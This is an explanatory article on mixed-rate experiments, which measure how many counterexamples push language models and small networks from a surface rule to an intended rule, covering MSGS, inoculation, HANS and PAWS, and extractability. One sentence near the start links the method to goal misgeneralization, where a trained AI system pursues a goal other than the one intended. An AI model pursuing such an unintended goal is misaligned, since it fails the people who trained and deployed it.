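# How many counterexamples it takes to switch a network from a surface rule to an intended rule

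## What is a mixed-rate experiment, and what does its curve measure?

The examples used to train a neural network often fit more than one rule. A mixed-rate experiment measures how much evidence it takes to move a network from one such rule to another. The experimenter starts with training data on which an intended rule (the one the designer wants) and a simpler surface rule give the same answers, then mixes in a small, known share of examples on which the two rules disagree. After training the network on this mixture, the experimenter checks which rule it follows on new cases. Repeating this at several shares yields a curve.

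The method grew out of research on how networks learn grammar, but the same problem can arise in training any AI system to pursue a goal, because the training data may fit some other goal equally well. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization.

### One task, two rules

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a set of tasks of this kind, called MSGS, in *Learning Which Features Matter*. In one task, the network reads a sentence and outputs 1 or 0. The intended rule is a grammatical one, which is to output 1 if the main verb ends in "-ing". But in the training data, the word "the" appears in every sentence labeled 1 and in none labeled 0. The surface rule "output 1 if the sentence contains 'the'" therefore also gets every training example right.

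The main verb's "-ing" is the intended feature and the word "the" is the surface feature. Each may be present or absent, which makes four types of sentence:

| | Surface feature present ("the") | Surface feature absent (no "the") |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended feature present** (main verb in "-ing") | Ambiguous, label 1: "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase." | Intended-only counterexample, label 1: the same sentence with "some vase" |
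| **Intended feature absent** (main verb not in "-ing") | Surface-only counterexample, label 0: the sentence on the right with "the vase" | Ambiguous, label 0: "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase." |

Changing one word near the end of the sentence moves it from an ambiguous cell to a counterexample cell. Every sentence in the table contains an "-ing" somewhere, so a network has to find the main verb and cannot rely on detecting "-ing" alone.

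A counterexample is a training example on which the rules disagree and the label follows the intended one. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) divides counterexamples into "strong-only" (intended-only) and "weak-only" (surface-only), and points out that the two kinds differ a good deal in how hard they are to produce. For example, when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a common surface rule is to answer yes if the sentences share most of their words. Templates can generate any number of surface-only counterexamples, such as "man bites dog" paired with "dog bites man". An intended-only counterexample, in which one sentence follows from the other without sharing most of its words, probably needs a human writer.

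If the training set contains only ambiguous sentences, both rules fit it without error, and more data of the same kind will not help distinguish them. Which rule the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some of the functions that fit the data rather than others. This bias comes from the architecture, the training procedure and whatever the network learned earlier.

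In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted both a rule that only checks whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and a rule that also requires them to nest properly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training type. On strings such as ")(", where the count is equal but the nesting is wrong, their behavior fell into clusters. Some networks classified these strings by count, some by nesting, and a small group by the first symbol alone. The first-symbol rule fails on half of the negative training strings, and these networks did not use it on strings of the training type. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting. Deeper ones could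 learn either counting or nesting, depending on the random seed and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Which rule is "simpler" therefore depends partly on the network, and a network can also learn a third rule that nobody designed.

### From withheld evidence to small doses

Training on ambiguous data alone is an old idea in linguistics. English speakers turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question by moving "can" to the front. A child could explain this by a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb) or a hierarchical one (move the auxiliary of the main verb). The two rules produce different questions only for sentences like "My walrus that will eat can giggle." Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate constraint, because they may never hear questions formed from such sentences and yet settle on the hierarchical rule. This is called the argument from the poverty of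 the stimulus. Other linguists dispute that the evidence is so rare.

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested the argument on networks without any such constraint. They trained 1,200 recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and withheld every question that distinguishes the rules. The networks covered six architectures and two artificial fragments of English, with 100 random initializations for each combination. Only one architecture showed a strong preference for the hierarchical rule. All six followed it more often when the language also had subject-verb agreement, which is evidence about sentence structure in general but not directly about questions.

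An experiment like this tests only one level of direct evidence, zero. Children presumably hear some, so Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023), in *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, put a few disambiguating sentences back in, at "injection rates" of 0, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) argues that a rigorous test has to vary the direct evidence explicitly and use about as much text as a child hears.

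The idea of a dose came from a different problem. By the late 2010s researchers had built many "challenge" datasets on which language systems did badly, and it was unclear what the failures meant. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed to take a trained system, train it a little further on a small number of challenge examples, and test it again on both the original and the challenge data. They described three outcomes:

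1. The system now does well on both. The original training data had a gap, and the network could learn the missing part all along.
2. Neither score moves. The weakness lies in the network itself.
3. The score on the original data falls, whatever happens on the challenge data. The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because one of them contains a shortcut that the other lacks.

All three outcomes occurred. One challenge set for sentence-pair judgments added the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, to catch systems that take any negation word as a sign of contradiction. For one of the two networks tested, 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the original training data, closed over 90% of the performance gap. A set with misspelled words gave the second outcome, with hardly any improvement however many examples were used. On a set about numerical reasoning, the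 same network closed the whole gap after 100 examples but lost accuracy on the original data. It probably learned crude rules rather than arithmetic, since Liu and colleagues found that three such rules about phrases like "more than" solve 82% of that set.

So a quick recovery may mean that the network has learned another surface rule from the challenge data. Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, had the same problem when they inoculated a larger model on 36 linguistic phenomena, with 10 to 1,000 examples per label. The model reached high accuracy on about 64% of them. But on a third of the phenomena, a version that was given only the second sentence of each pair also scored high, and its answers could not have been based on how the two sentences relate.

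The 2019 version of inoculation introduces the challenge examples in a separate phase after the original training. Warstadt and colleagues kept the name but put the examples in the ambiguous training set, which is the mixed-rate design.

### The design, step by step

The experiment begins with a check that the network can learn each feature separately. Warstadt and colleagues trained on unambiguous versions of their tasks, one feature at a time, and discarded the results of networks that failed. If a network cannot detect the form of the main verb, its reliance on "the" is not evidence that it prefers that feature.

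Next the experimenter fixes the ambiguous training set and picks a series of counterexample rates, starting from zero. Counterexamples can either replace ambiguous examples or be added to them. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the data, which kept the training set the same size. Jha and colleagues started from 200,000 ambiguous examples and added between 0 and 100,000 counterexamples of each kind, in every combination. The largest additions doubled the training set, and adding many counterexamples of only one kind also shifted the balance between the labels, so they had to correct for both effects in their statistics. It helps if each larger set of counterexamples contains the smaller ones, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, where a set of 100 included the 5 from a smaller set. Otherwise a jump in the curve might come from which examples were drawn rather than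 how many.

The experimenter then trains new networks at each rate, using the same settings and several random seeds. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The number of seeds varies widely between studies. Kuribayashi and Baldwin used two per setting, Jha and colleagues used about three, and McCoy and colleagues used 100.

The last step is to test the network on new cases where the rules disagree. These cases should differ from the training data in more than the feature under study, because a network can memorize templates and keywords. Warstadt and colleagues wrote separate sentence templates for the test. Jha and colleagues, whose examples were sequences of numbers, used numbers that never occurred in training.

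### Reading the curve

The result is a dose-response curve that plots how far the network follows the intended rule against the rate or number of counterexamples. The measure may be accuracy on cases where the two rules disagree. Warstadt and colleagues used a correlation between the network's answers and the intended labels, which runs from −1 (always the surface rule) through 0 (neither) to 1 (always the intended rule).

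A recent example with results for every seed comes from Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained small language models on a corpus of simple stories and tested the rule that "an" goes before a vowel. Their ladder ran downwards: at each step they changed a larger share of the corpus's "an" before vowels into "a". Read from the bottom up, it gives the accuracy on new cases as support for the rule increases:

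| Share of "an" left in place | Accuracy, three seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.25, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.28, 0.13, 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 33% | 0.66, 0.37, 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.76, 0.69, 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.96 |

The starting height is the score at dose zero. In a true mixed-rate experiment, the data at that dose are fully ambiguous, so the height measures only inductive bias. In the "an" ladder, the height is zero simply because the edited text contradicts the rule every time.

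The switch point is the dose at which the network begins to follow the intended rule on most cases where the two rules give different answers. For the mean of these three seeds, it is just above 33%. An experiment can only place the switch point between two of the doses tried, so a design that goes straight from 0.3% to 1% leaves a threefold uncertainty. The 33% figure also does not carry over to other designs. Each altered "an" is evidence against the rule, but an ambiguous example is compatible with both rules, so a far smaller share of counterexamples might outweigh ambiguous examples.

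The plateau is the height at which further counterexamples stop helping. If the plateau is well below the score from the single-feature check, the network can detect the intended feature but does not fully rely on it.

The slope shows how much extra evidence lies between the first effect and the full one. If the mean climbs gently, each network might be shifting gradually, or each might be switching all at once, with more of them switched at each dose. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures for the question-formation task, varying the sentence types in a secondary copying task and adding no counterexamples. Every network was perfect on ambiguous test questions. On questions where the rules disagree, all the runs that had stabilized ended at either 0% or 100%, and with some mixtures both results occurred among seeds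 trained on identical data. Other runs swung back and forth between the rules during training. An average of 50% would describe almost none of the stable networks, so the plot should show the spread across seeds. In the "an" ladder, the seeds agree closely at both ends and scatter in the middle, by 0.34 at the 25% step.

A curve also applies only to a particular length of training. In another run by Li and Sreedhar, a model trained on web text applied a pronoun rule correctly in 94% of test cases after 925 steps but in almost none after 3,500, although the data stream had not changed. Adding supporting evidence to the web text did not bring the rule back, even at densities up to three times that of the story corpus, where the rule survives. A curve measured by removing evidence from one corpus is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding it to another.

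### Four accuracies instead of one

A single score can hide what the network has learned. In the "-ing" task, these are the accuracies that four simple rules would produce in the cells of the two-by-two table:

| Rule the network follows | Both features | Intended only | Surface only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Surface rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
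| Always output 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always output 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who tries only sentences with an "-ing" main verb and no "the" cannot tell a network with the intended rule from one that always outputs 1. When the two cells where the rules disagree are pooled, a network that always outputs 1 or always outputs 0 scores 50%, the same as coin-flipping.

Jha and colleagues reported all four accuracies for this reason. When they added intended-only counterexamples, up to about 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on new intended-only cases and on cases with both features, but stayed flat or fell in the other two cells. The networks were answering 1 more often when the surface feature was absent, which they could do without having learned the intended feature. All four accuracies began to rise together only with more counterexamples, so a switch point taken from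 the intended-only cell alone would have been too low.

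## How many counterexamples does a pretrained language model need?

A network's earlier training affects which of two rules it learns from ambiguous data. For a language model, most of that training is pretraining, in which it predicts missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Developers then often fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of labeled examples for one task. Warstadt and colleagues built MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set) to test whether a model with more pretraining needs fewer counterexamples in fine-tuning. It generally does. For one pair of rules, ten counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences were enough for the most heavily pretrained model to learn the intended rule. Models with less pretraining needed about a hundred, and those with the least never learned it.

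### Twenty pairs of rules

The task with "-ing" and "the" is one of 20 in MSGS. Each task pairs one of four grammatical features, which serves as the intended feature, with one of five surface features:

| Feature | Question that decides the label | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | | | |
| Morphology | Is there an irregular past-tense verb? | "The cats slept." | "The cats meow." |
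| Syntactic category | Is there an adjective? | "Lincoln was tall." | "Lincoln was president." |
| Syntactic construction | Is it a "control" construction? | "Sue is eager to sleep." | "Sue is likely to sleep." |
| Syntactic position | Is the main verb in "-ing" form? | "Cats who eat mice are purring." | "Cats who are eating mice purr." |
| **Surface** | | | |
| Absolute position | Is the first word "the"? | "The cat chased a mouse." | "A cat chased a mouse." |
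| Length | Is the sentence longer than a set number of words? | "The cat chased a mouse." | "The cat meowed." |
| Lexical content | Does "the" occur? | "That cat chased the mouse." | "That cat chased a mouse." |
| Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? | "The cat chased a mouse." | "A cat chased the mouse." |
| Orthography | Is the sentence in title case? | "The Cat Chased a Mouse." | "The cat chased a mouse." |

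The control construction is the least familiar of these. In "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who sleeps. In "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes her sleeping rather than Sue herself. The two sentences have the same word order, so a network has to use the grammatical properties of "eager" and "likely" to tell them apart.

Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, which often produced odd statements such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes." This should not matter, because none of the nine features depends on whether a sentence is plausible. Where a feature depends on particular words, such as irregular verbs, they used different words for training and testing.

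They tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained 12 of these on text from Wikipedia and the book site Smashwords, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was RoBERTa-base, a publicly available model whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on nine control tasks, one for each feature, and on the 20 ambiguous tasks at four counterexample rates (0, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%). With three learning rates for every task, this makes 267 runs per model and 3,471 in total.

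Each group of generated sentences in MSGS supplied a matched pair of counterexamples, one intended-only sentence with label 1 and one surface-only sentence with label 0. Jha and colleagues, who used intended-only counterexamples, saw a bias toward predicting 1. That bias doesn't improve the score in MSGS, because both the training doses and the test use matched pairs, and each additional intended-only sentence the model gets right is offset by a surface-only sentence it gets wrong. A switch point from MSGS is therefore not directly comparable with one from a study that adds only one kind of counterexample.

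### The linguistic bias score

The score for each run is the correlation introduced earlier, which Warstadt and colleagues call the linguistic bias score (LBS). It is the Matthews correlation, a standard statistic for yes-or-no classification. TP and TN are the numbers of correct 1s and correct 0s, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong 1s and wrong 0s:

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

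The MSGS test set contains equal numbers of intended-only and surface-only sentences, so the formula simplifies. If *a* is the accuracy on intended-only sentences and *b* the accuracy on surface-only ones, then:

LBS = (*a* + *b* − 1) / √[1 − (*a* − *b*)²]

When the two accuracies are equal, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1. A network that is right on 75% of both kinds scores 0.5, and one that is right on 50% of both scores 0. The switch point is thus the dose at which the score rises above zero. A network that always outputs 1 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. By convention this counts as 0, the same score as guessing.

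The control tasks use the same statistic. If a model scored below 0.7 on a feature's control task at some learning rate, Warstadt and colleagues excluded its results at that learning rate from every task with that feature. If errors are spread evenly over the two labels, a score of 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy.

### The switch point for each amount of pretraining

Pooled over all 20 tasks, the models switched at these doses:

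| Words of pretraining | Switch point (share of training data) | Counterexamples in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Not complete at 1% | More than 100, if any number is enough |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already under way at 0% | 0 for some tasks |

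Without counterexamples, all the models pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer followed the surface rule overall. RoBERTa-base followed the intended rule in many runs and the surface rule in many others.

The models with the least and most pretraining text also differed from the rest in other ways. Those trained on 1 million words had 45 million parameters (adjustable weights), while all the others had 125 million. Warstadt and colleagues had tried several sizes and kept small ones here to avoid overfitting. RoBERTa-base is a single model from another research team, and its pretraining text also included news, web pages and stories. The comparison between 10 million and 1 billion words is cleaner because the models were the same size and the mixture of text was about the same. Over that range, a hundred times as much text lowered the switch point by one dose level.

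The case of ten counterexamples comes from the task that pairs irregular past-tense verbs with title case. In the ambiguous training data, every sentence with an irregular past-tense verb is in title case, and no other sentence is. RoBERTa-base learned the verb rule once 0.1% of the training data, or 10 sentences in 10,000, broke this pattern. Fine-tuning went through the data five times in batches of 16, so only 50 of the 50,000 sentences the model processed were counterexamples, and at least 98% of the training steps contained none. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words learned the verb rule reliably only when 1% of the training data, or 100 sentences, were counterexamples. Those pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case as the number of counterexamples increased, but they never learned the verb rule.

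The billion-word models needed more counterexamples on this task than their pooled switch point of 10 to 30, which is an average across tasks where they behaved very differently.

### Sentence length against title case

Most of the models followed the intended rule even with no counterexamples when the surface feature was sentence length, but they strongly favored the surface rule when it was title case. The word "the" and the order of "the" and "a" fell between these two in how strongly the models favored the surface rule. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually followed the intended rule without any counterexamples on the tasks with "the".

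So the same model, with the same pretraining and fine-tuning settings, may need no counterexamples for one pair of rules and a hundred for another. This may be partly because some features are easier to read out of a network's representation than others, a property researchers call extractability. *More Room for Language* (2024), which applied MSGS to models pretrained with access to retrieved text, found that length was the hardest surface feature to detect and morphology the easiest grammatical one. This fits the results for length and makes the results for title case more striking, since models needed many counterexamples to switch from a title-case rule to one based on morphology, even though morphology was the easiest grammatical feature to detect.

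### Detecting a feature comes long before relying on it

On the control tasks, most models scored near the maximum on most features, even on sentences from new templates. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, where the models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly.

By 100 million words of pretraining, the models could detect all four grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label. Yet on ambiguous data they still followed the surface rule, and it took dozens of counterexamples to change that. Only RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 300 times as much text, regularly preferred the intended rule without any counterexamples. The preference must emerge between 1 billion and 30 billion words, but the study included no models in that range. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that pretraining contributes to this preference mainly by teaching a model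 which features matter, and much less by teaching it to detect them.

Another possible explanation for the same results is that additional pretraining keeps making grammatical features easier to read out long after the control scores have reached their maximum, and that the preference follows from this. The control scores would not reveal such a change, because a control task tests whether the model can find a feature when it is the only useful one, not how easily the model finds it compared with a rival. Under either explanation, evidence that a model represents a concept is poor evidence that fine-tuning on ambiguous data will make it use the concept.

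MSGS covers only a few narrow features, and Warstadt and colleagues warned that RoBERTa-base still adopted surface rules on more realistic tasks. Judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, requires combining knowledge of grammar, word meaning and the world, and they expected that a model would need more data to learn to prefer such combinations.

### Counterexamples already present in ordinary datasets

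Ordinary datasets usually contain a few counterexamples by accident. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked whether these explain why pretrained models do better than others on challenge tests. They used two large datasets with a well-known surface rule:

- MNLI has 393,000 pairs of sentences for judging whether the second follows from the first, and its surface rule is the word-overlap rule described earlier. In 727 pairs (0.18%), every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, but the answer is no.
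- QQP has 364,000 pairs of questions, and the task is to judge whether they mean the same. The surface rule is to answer yes if they contain the same words. In 247 pairs (0.07%), the words are the same but the meanings differ.

All of these are surface-only counterexamples. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on each dataset, with five seeds, and tested them on the challenge sets HANS for MNLI and PAWS for QQP, whose examples break the surface rule. A model that always follows the overlap rule scores about 50% on HANS. BERT is an earlier model with the same design as RoBERTa, pretrained on about a tenth as much text.

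| Model | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT architecture, no pretraining | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, scores rose with model size and with the amount of pretraining. To check whether the counterexamples were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed pairs with the answer "no" from the training data, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. By the time they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did no better than the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs had no such effect. The pretrained models had therefore learned from a small minority of the training examples, rather than from general knowledge of language, that overlap is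 unreliable. Pretraining made them better at learning from those examples.

However, the counterexamples in natural data are hard to count. The 6.4% comes to about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. Pairs with high but incomplete overlap seem to provide weaker evidence against the surface rule, so 727 understates the amount of counterevidence in the data.

Pretraining made hardly any difference on PAWS, partly because there were fewer counterexamples and partly because the pattern is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS, they improved slowly and struggled to reach 90% even with the full set. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, against 9.2) and more complex, and their meaning often depends on which of two words comes first.

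Counterexamples of one type also did not fully make up for a shortage of the others. HANS has three types of misleading overlap. In the "lexical overlap" type, the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. In the "subsequence" type, it is an unbroken stretch of the first sentence, and in the "constituent" type, it is a complete grammatical unit of the first sentence. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are of the lexical overlap type. BERT-base scored 75.8% on that type but only 59.1% on constituents and 52.7% on subsequences, barely above what the overlap rule would achieve.

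The length of fine-tuning also matters. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples leveled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. With the same training examples, BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS in Tu and colleagues' study and 53.8% in an earlier study that stopped training sooner. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off will therefore overestimate how many counterexamples the model needs. In MSGS, Warstadt and colleagues used five passes after pilot runs showed no benefit from more.

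Tu and colleagues also trained models on several related datasets at once, which raised BERT-base's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 same-word counterexamples from QQP, about 0.06% of the dataset, the score fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Most of the gain from the extra datasets therefore depended on those 228 counterexamples. The extra datasets helped the model learn from the counterexamples but could not replace them.

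### Which pretraining text produces the preference

If pretraining lowers the number of counterexamples a model needs, the kind of pretraining text may matter as well as the amount. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, studied this with T5, a transformer that turns one text into another. They fine-tuned their models on 100,000 examples of question formation, where the intended rule is to move the auxiliary of the main verb. All the examples fit both the surface rule and the intended rule, so the results show how far the models favored the intended rule without counterexamples, not how many counterexamples it would take to switch them.

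The models moved the correct auxiliary in well over half of the test questions after pretraining on only 5 million words of speech addressed to children. They needed 100 million words of web text or Simple English Wikipedia, or 1 billion words of regular Wikipedia, to reach a similar level. Child-directed speech has a smaller vocabulary and shorter sentences, and either might make grammatical structure easier to learn. Mueller and Linzen did not separate their effects.

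Adding the child-directed speech to a larger body of text did not help. Models pretrained on the 5 million words of child-directed speech alone moved the correct auxiliary in 73% of cases. Models pretrained on 100 million words of web text did so in 67% of cases, and this fell to 60% when the child-directed speech was added. With regular Wikipedia, the figure fell from 27% to 20%. So the results depended on what the pretraining data as a whole were like, not on whether they contained the helpful text.

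The network's depth also mattered. In a set of publicly available T5 models, reducing the number of layers weakened the preference for the intended rule much more than making the layers narrower, even when the parameter count was similar. The result again depended on which two rules were competing. On a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, nearly all the larger models followed the intended rule whatever their pretraining text.

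These results make it unlikely that models begin to prefer grammatical rules after any fixed number of words. The results are also somewhat noisy. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each configuration only once, and their scores did not always rise with more text. Their model of the same design scored 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia but 27% after 100 million.

### Later measurements with MSGS

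The largest reuse of MSGS was in the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain language models on 10 million or 100 million words, about as much as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The organizers used six of the 20 ambiguous tasks and added no counterexamples, so each model has only one result, at dose zero. For comparison, they also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Two of the winning entries, ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, were trained on 100 million words.

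| Intended feature against surface feature | Llama 2 | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction against "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction against word order | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| "-ing" main verb against "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| "-ing" main verb against word order | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective against "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
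| Adjective against word order | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| **Mean** | **−0.24** | **−0.37** | **0.10** | **0.24** |

Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, far more than any model in the 2020 study, and it still followed the surface rule on four of the six tasks. Two models trained on a tiny fraction as much text did better on average. ELC-BERT has a modified architecture and went through its text more than 450 times. Contextualizer's training recombined chunks of its text into new contexts. A preference for the intended rule evidently depends on more than the amount of text.

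The challenge's headline MSGS scores are higher, such as 0.26 for Llama 2. They apparently average the ambiguous tasks with five control tasks, on which models usually do well. *Mini Minds* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2023) reports scores above 0.9 on most of the control tasks for its own entries. The headline scores are therefore weak evidence of which rule a model tends to follow.

The RoBERTa-base results also partly conflict with the original study. In 2020, the model usually favored the grammatical feature over "the" without any counterexamples. In the BabyLM version, it did so for adjectives and the control construction but scored −0.95 for the "-ing" main verb. The BabyLM organizers had removed sentences containing words rare in their pretraining text and used different fine-tuning settings, and they caution against comparing their scores with those on the full dataset. Still,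 if changes of this size can reverse a preference, the zero in RoBERTa-base's row of the switch-point table depends heavily on the details of the experiment.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) still lists MSGS among the tests of whether a model favors surface rules, but it describes the training sentences as unambiguous, when in the original design they were ambiguous. No known study has repeated the dose series on the large models of 2025 or 2026, and a score at dose zero doesn't show how many counterexamples a model needs to give up a surface rule. The 2020 models pretrained on 10 million words and on 1 billion words all followed the surface rule overall when there were no counterexamples, yet the billion-word models switched at a lower dose.

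## Why do some pairs of rules need a handful of counterexamples and others thousands?

Most models in the MSGS experiments followed a grammatical rule without any counterexamples when the competing surface feature was sentence length, but some needed a hundred when it was title case. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that such differences depend on how easily the network can extract the intended feature compared with the surface feature. Very few counterexamples should be enough if the two are equally easy to extract, but if the intended feature is much harder, the network should keep using the surface feature until the evidence against it is strong.

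The hypothesis was meant to reconcile two lines of research. Some researchers had shown that they could extract who did what to whom in a sentence from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. Others had found that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI still followed the word-overlap rule, although about 10% of the training pairs with such overlap contradicted it. Lovering and colleagues suspected that the representations contained the information about who did what, but that it was too hard to extract compared with word overlap.

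### Measuring extractability in bits

The measure of extractability comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). Suppose Alice has a set of inputs with their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9, 1 bit when it is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01, so labels that the classifier gets confidently wrong take the most bits to send.

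At the start, Alice and Bob have no trained classifier. In prequential (or online) coding, they train one as they go. Alice sends the first block of labels at a flat rate of log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same classifier on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₛ, and θᵢ is the classifier trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples, the total length is:

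L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁ | their inputs, θᵢ), summed over *i* = 1 to *S* − 1

This total is the prequential minimum description length (MDL) of the feature. Here is an invented example with 800 examples and two possible labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

| Labels sent | Easy feature: probability of correct label | Bits | Hard feature: probability of correct label | Bits |
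|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.5 (flat rate) | 100.0 | 0.5 (flat rate) | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.9 | 15.2 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| 201–400 | 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 147.4 |
| 401–800 | 0.99 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 60.8 |
| **Total** | | **123.9** | | **408.2** |

A classifier trained on all 800 examples might detect both features almost perfectly, but the hard feature requires more than three times as many bits because the classifier needed more data to learn it. Lovering and colleagues define relative extractability as the surface feature's MDL divided by the intended feature's MDL. If the easy feature is the surface one, the ratio is 124/408, or about 0.3. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

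Accuracy alone can be misleading about how well a representation encodes a property. Voita and Titov trained classifiers on the representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag assigned to the word at random. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the part-of-speech tags (93.7%), but the random tags had a longer description length (302,000 bits, compared with 173,000).

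Voita and Titov kept ELMo's representations fixed. Lovering and colleagues let all of their model's weights change while it learned to detect the feature, so they measured how quickly the whole model learns a feature in fine-tuning, not just what pretraining has stored in it.

### Four rules about ten numbers

Their first test used a small recurrent network with no pretraining. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the surface feature was always whether the sequence contained the number 2. They paired this with four intended features, shown here with shortened example sequences:

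| Intended feature | Example with both features | MDL of surface feature (bits) | MDL of intended feature (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 360 | 290 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 5 5 11 12 2 | 420 | 175,740 | 0.002 |
| Contains two equal neighbors | 11 12 3 3 2 | 370 | 242,200 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last number | 7 2 11 12 7 | 370 | 397,640 | 0.001 |

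The training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with surface-only counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the intended feature.

When the intended feature was "contains the number 1", the network made no errors in any of the four test cells once 0.1% of the data (200 sequences) were counterexamples. When the intended feature was "first number equals last number", the network failed to learn the intended rule even when a large share of the data were counterexamples (100,000 sequences at the highest rate).

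Detecting a 1 is easier than checking whether the first and last numbers match, because the network only has to recognize one symbol. To check for a match, it has to store the first number across the whole sequence and compare it with the last. With 50,000 possible numbers and 100,000 positive examples, each number also appears as the matching pair only about twice.

The networks with the harder features eventually correctly classified sequences that had both features, but not sequences that had only the intended feature. The training data contained no such sequences, so a network could fit all of it by requiring both features.

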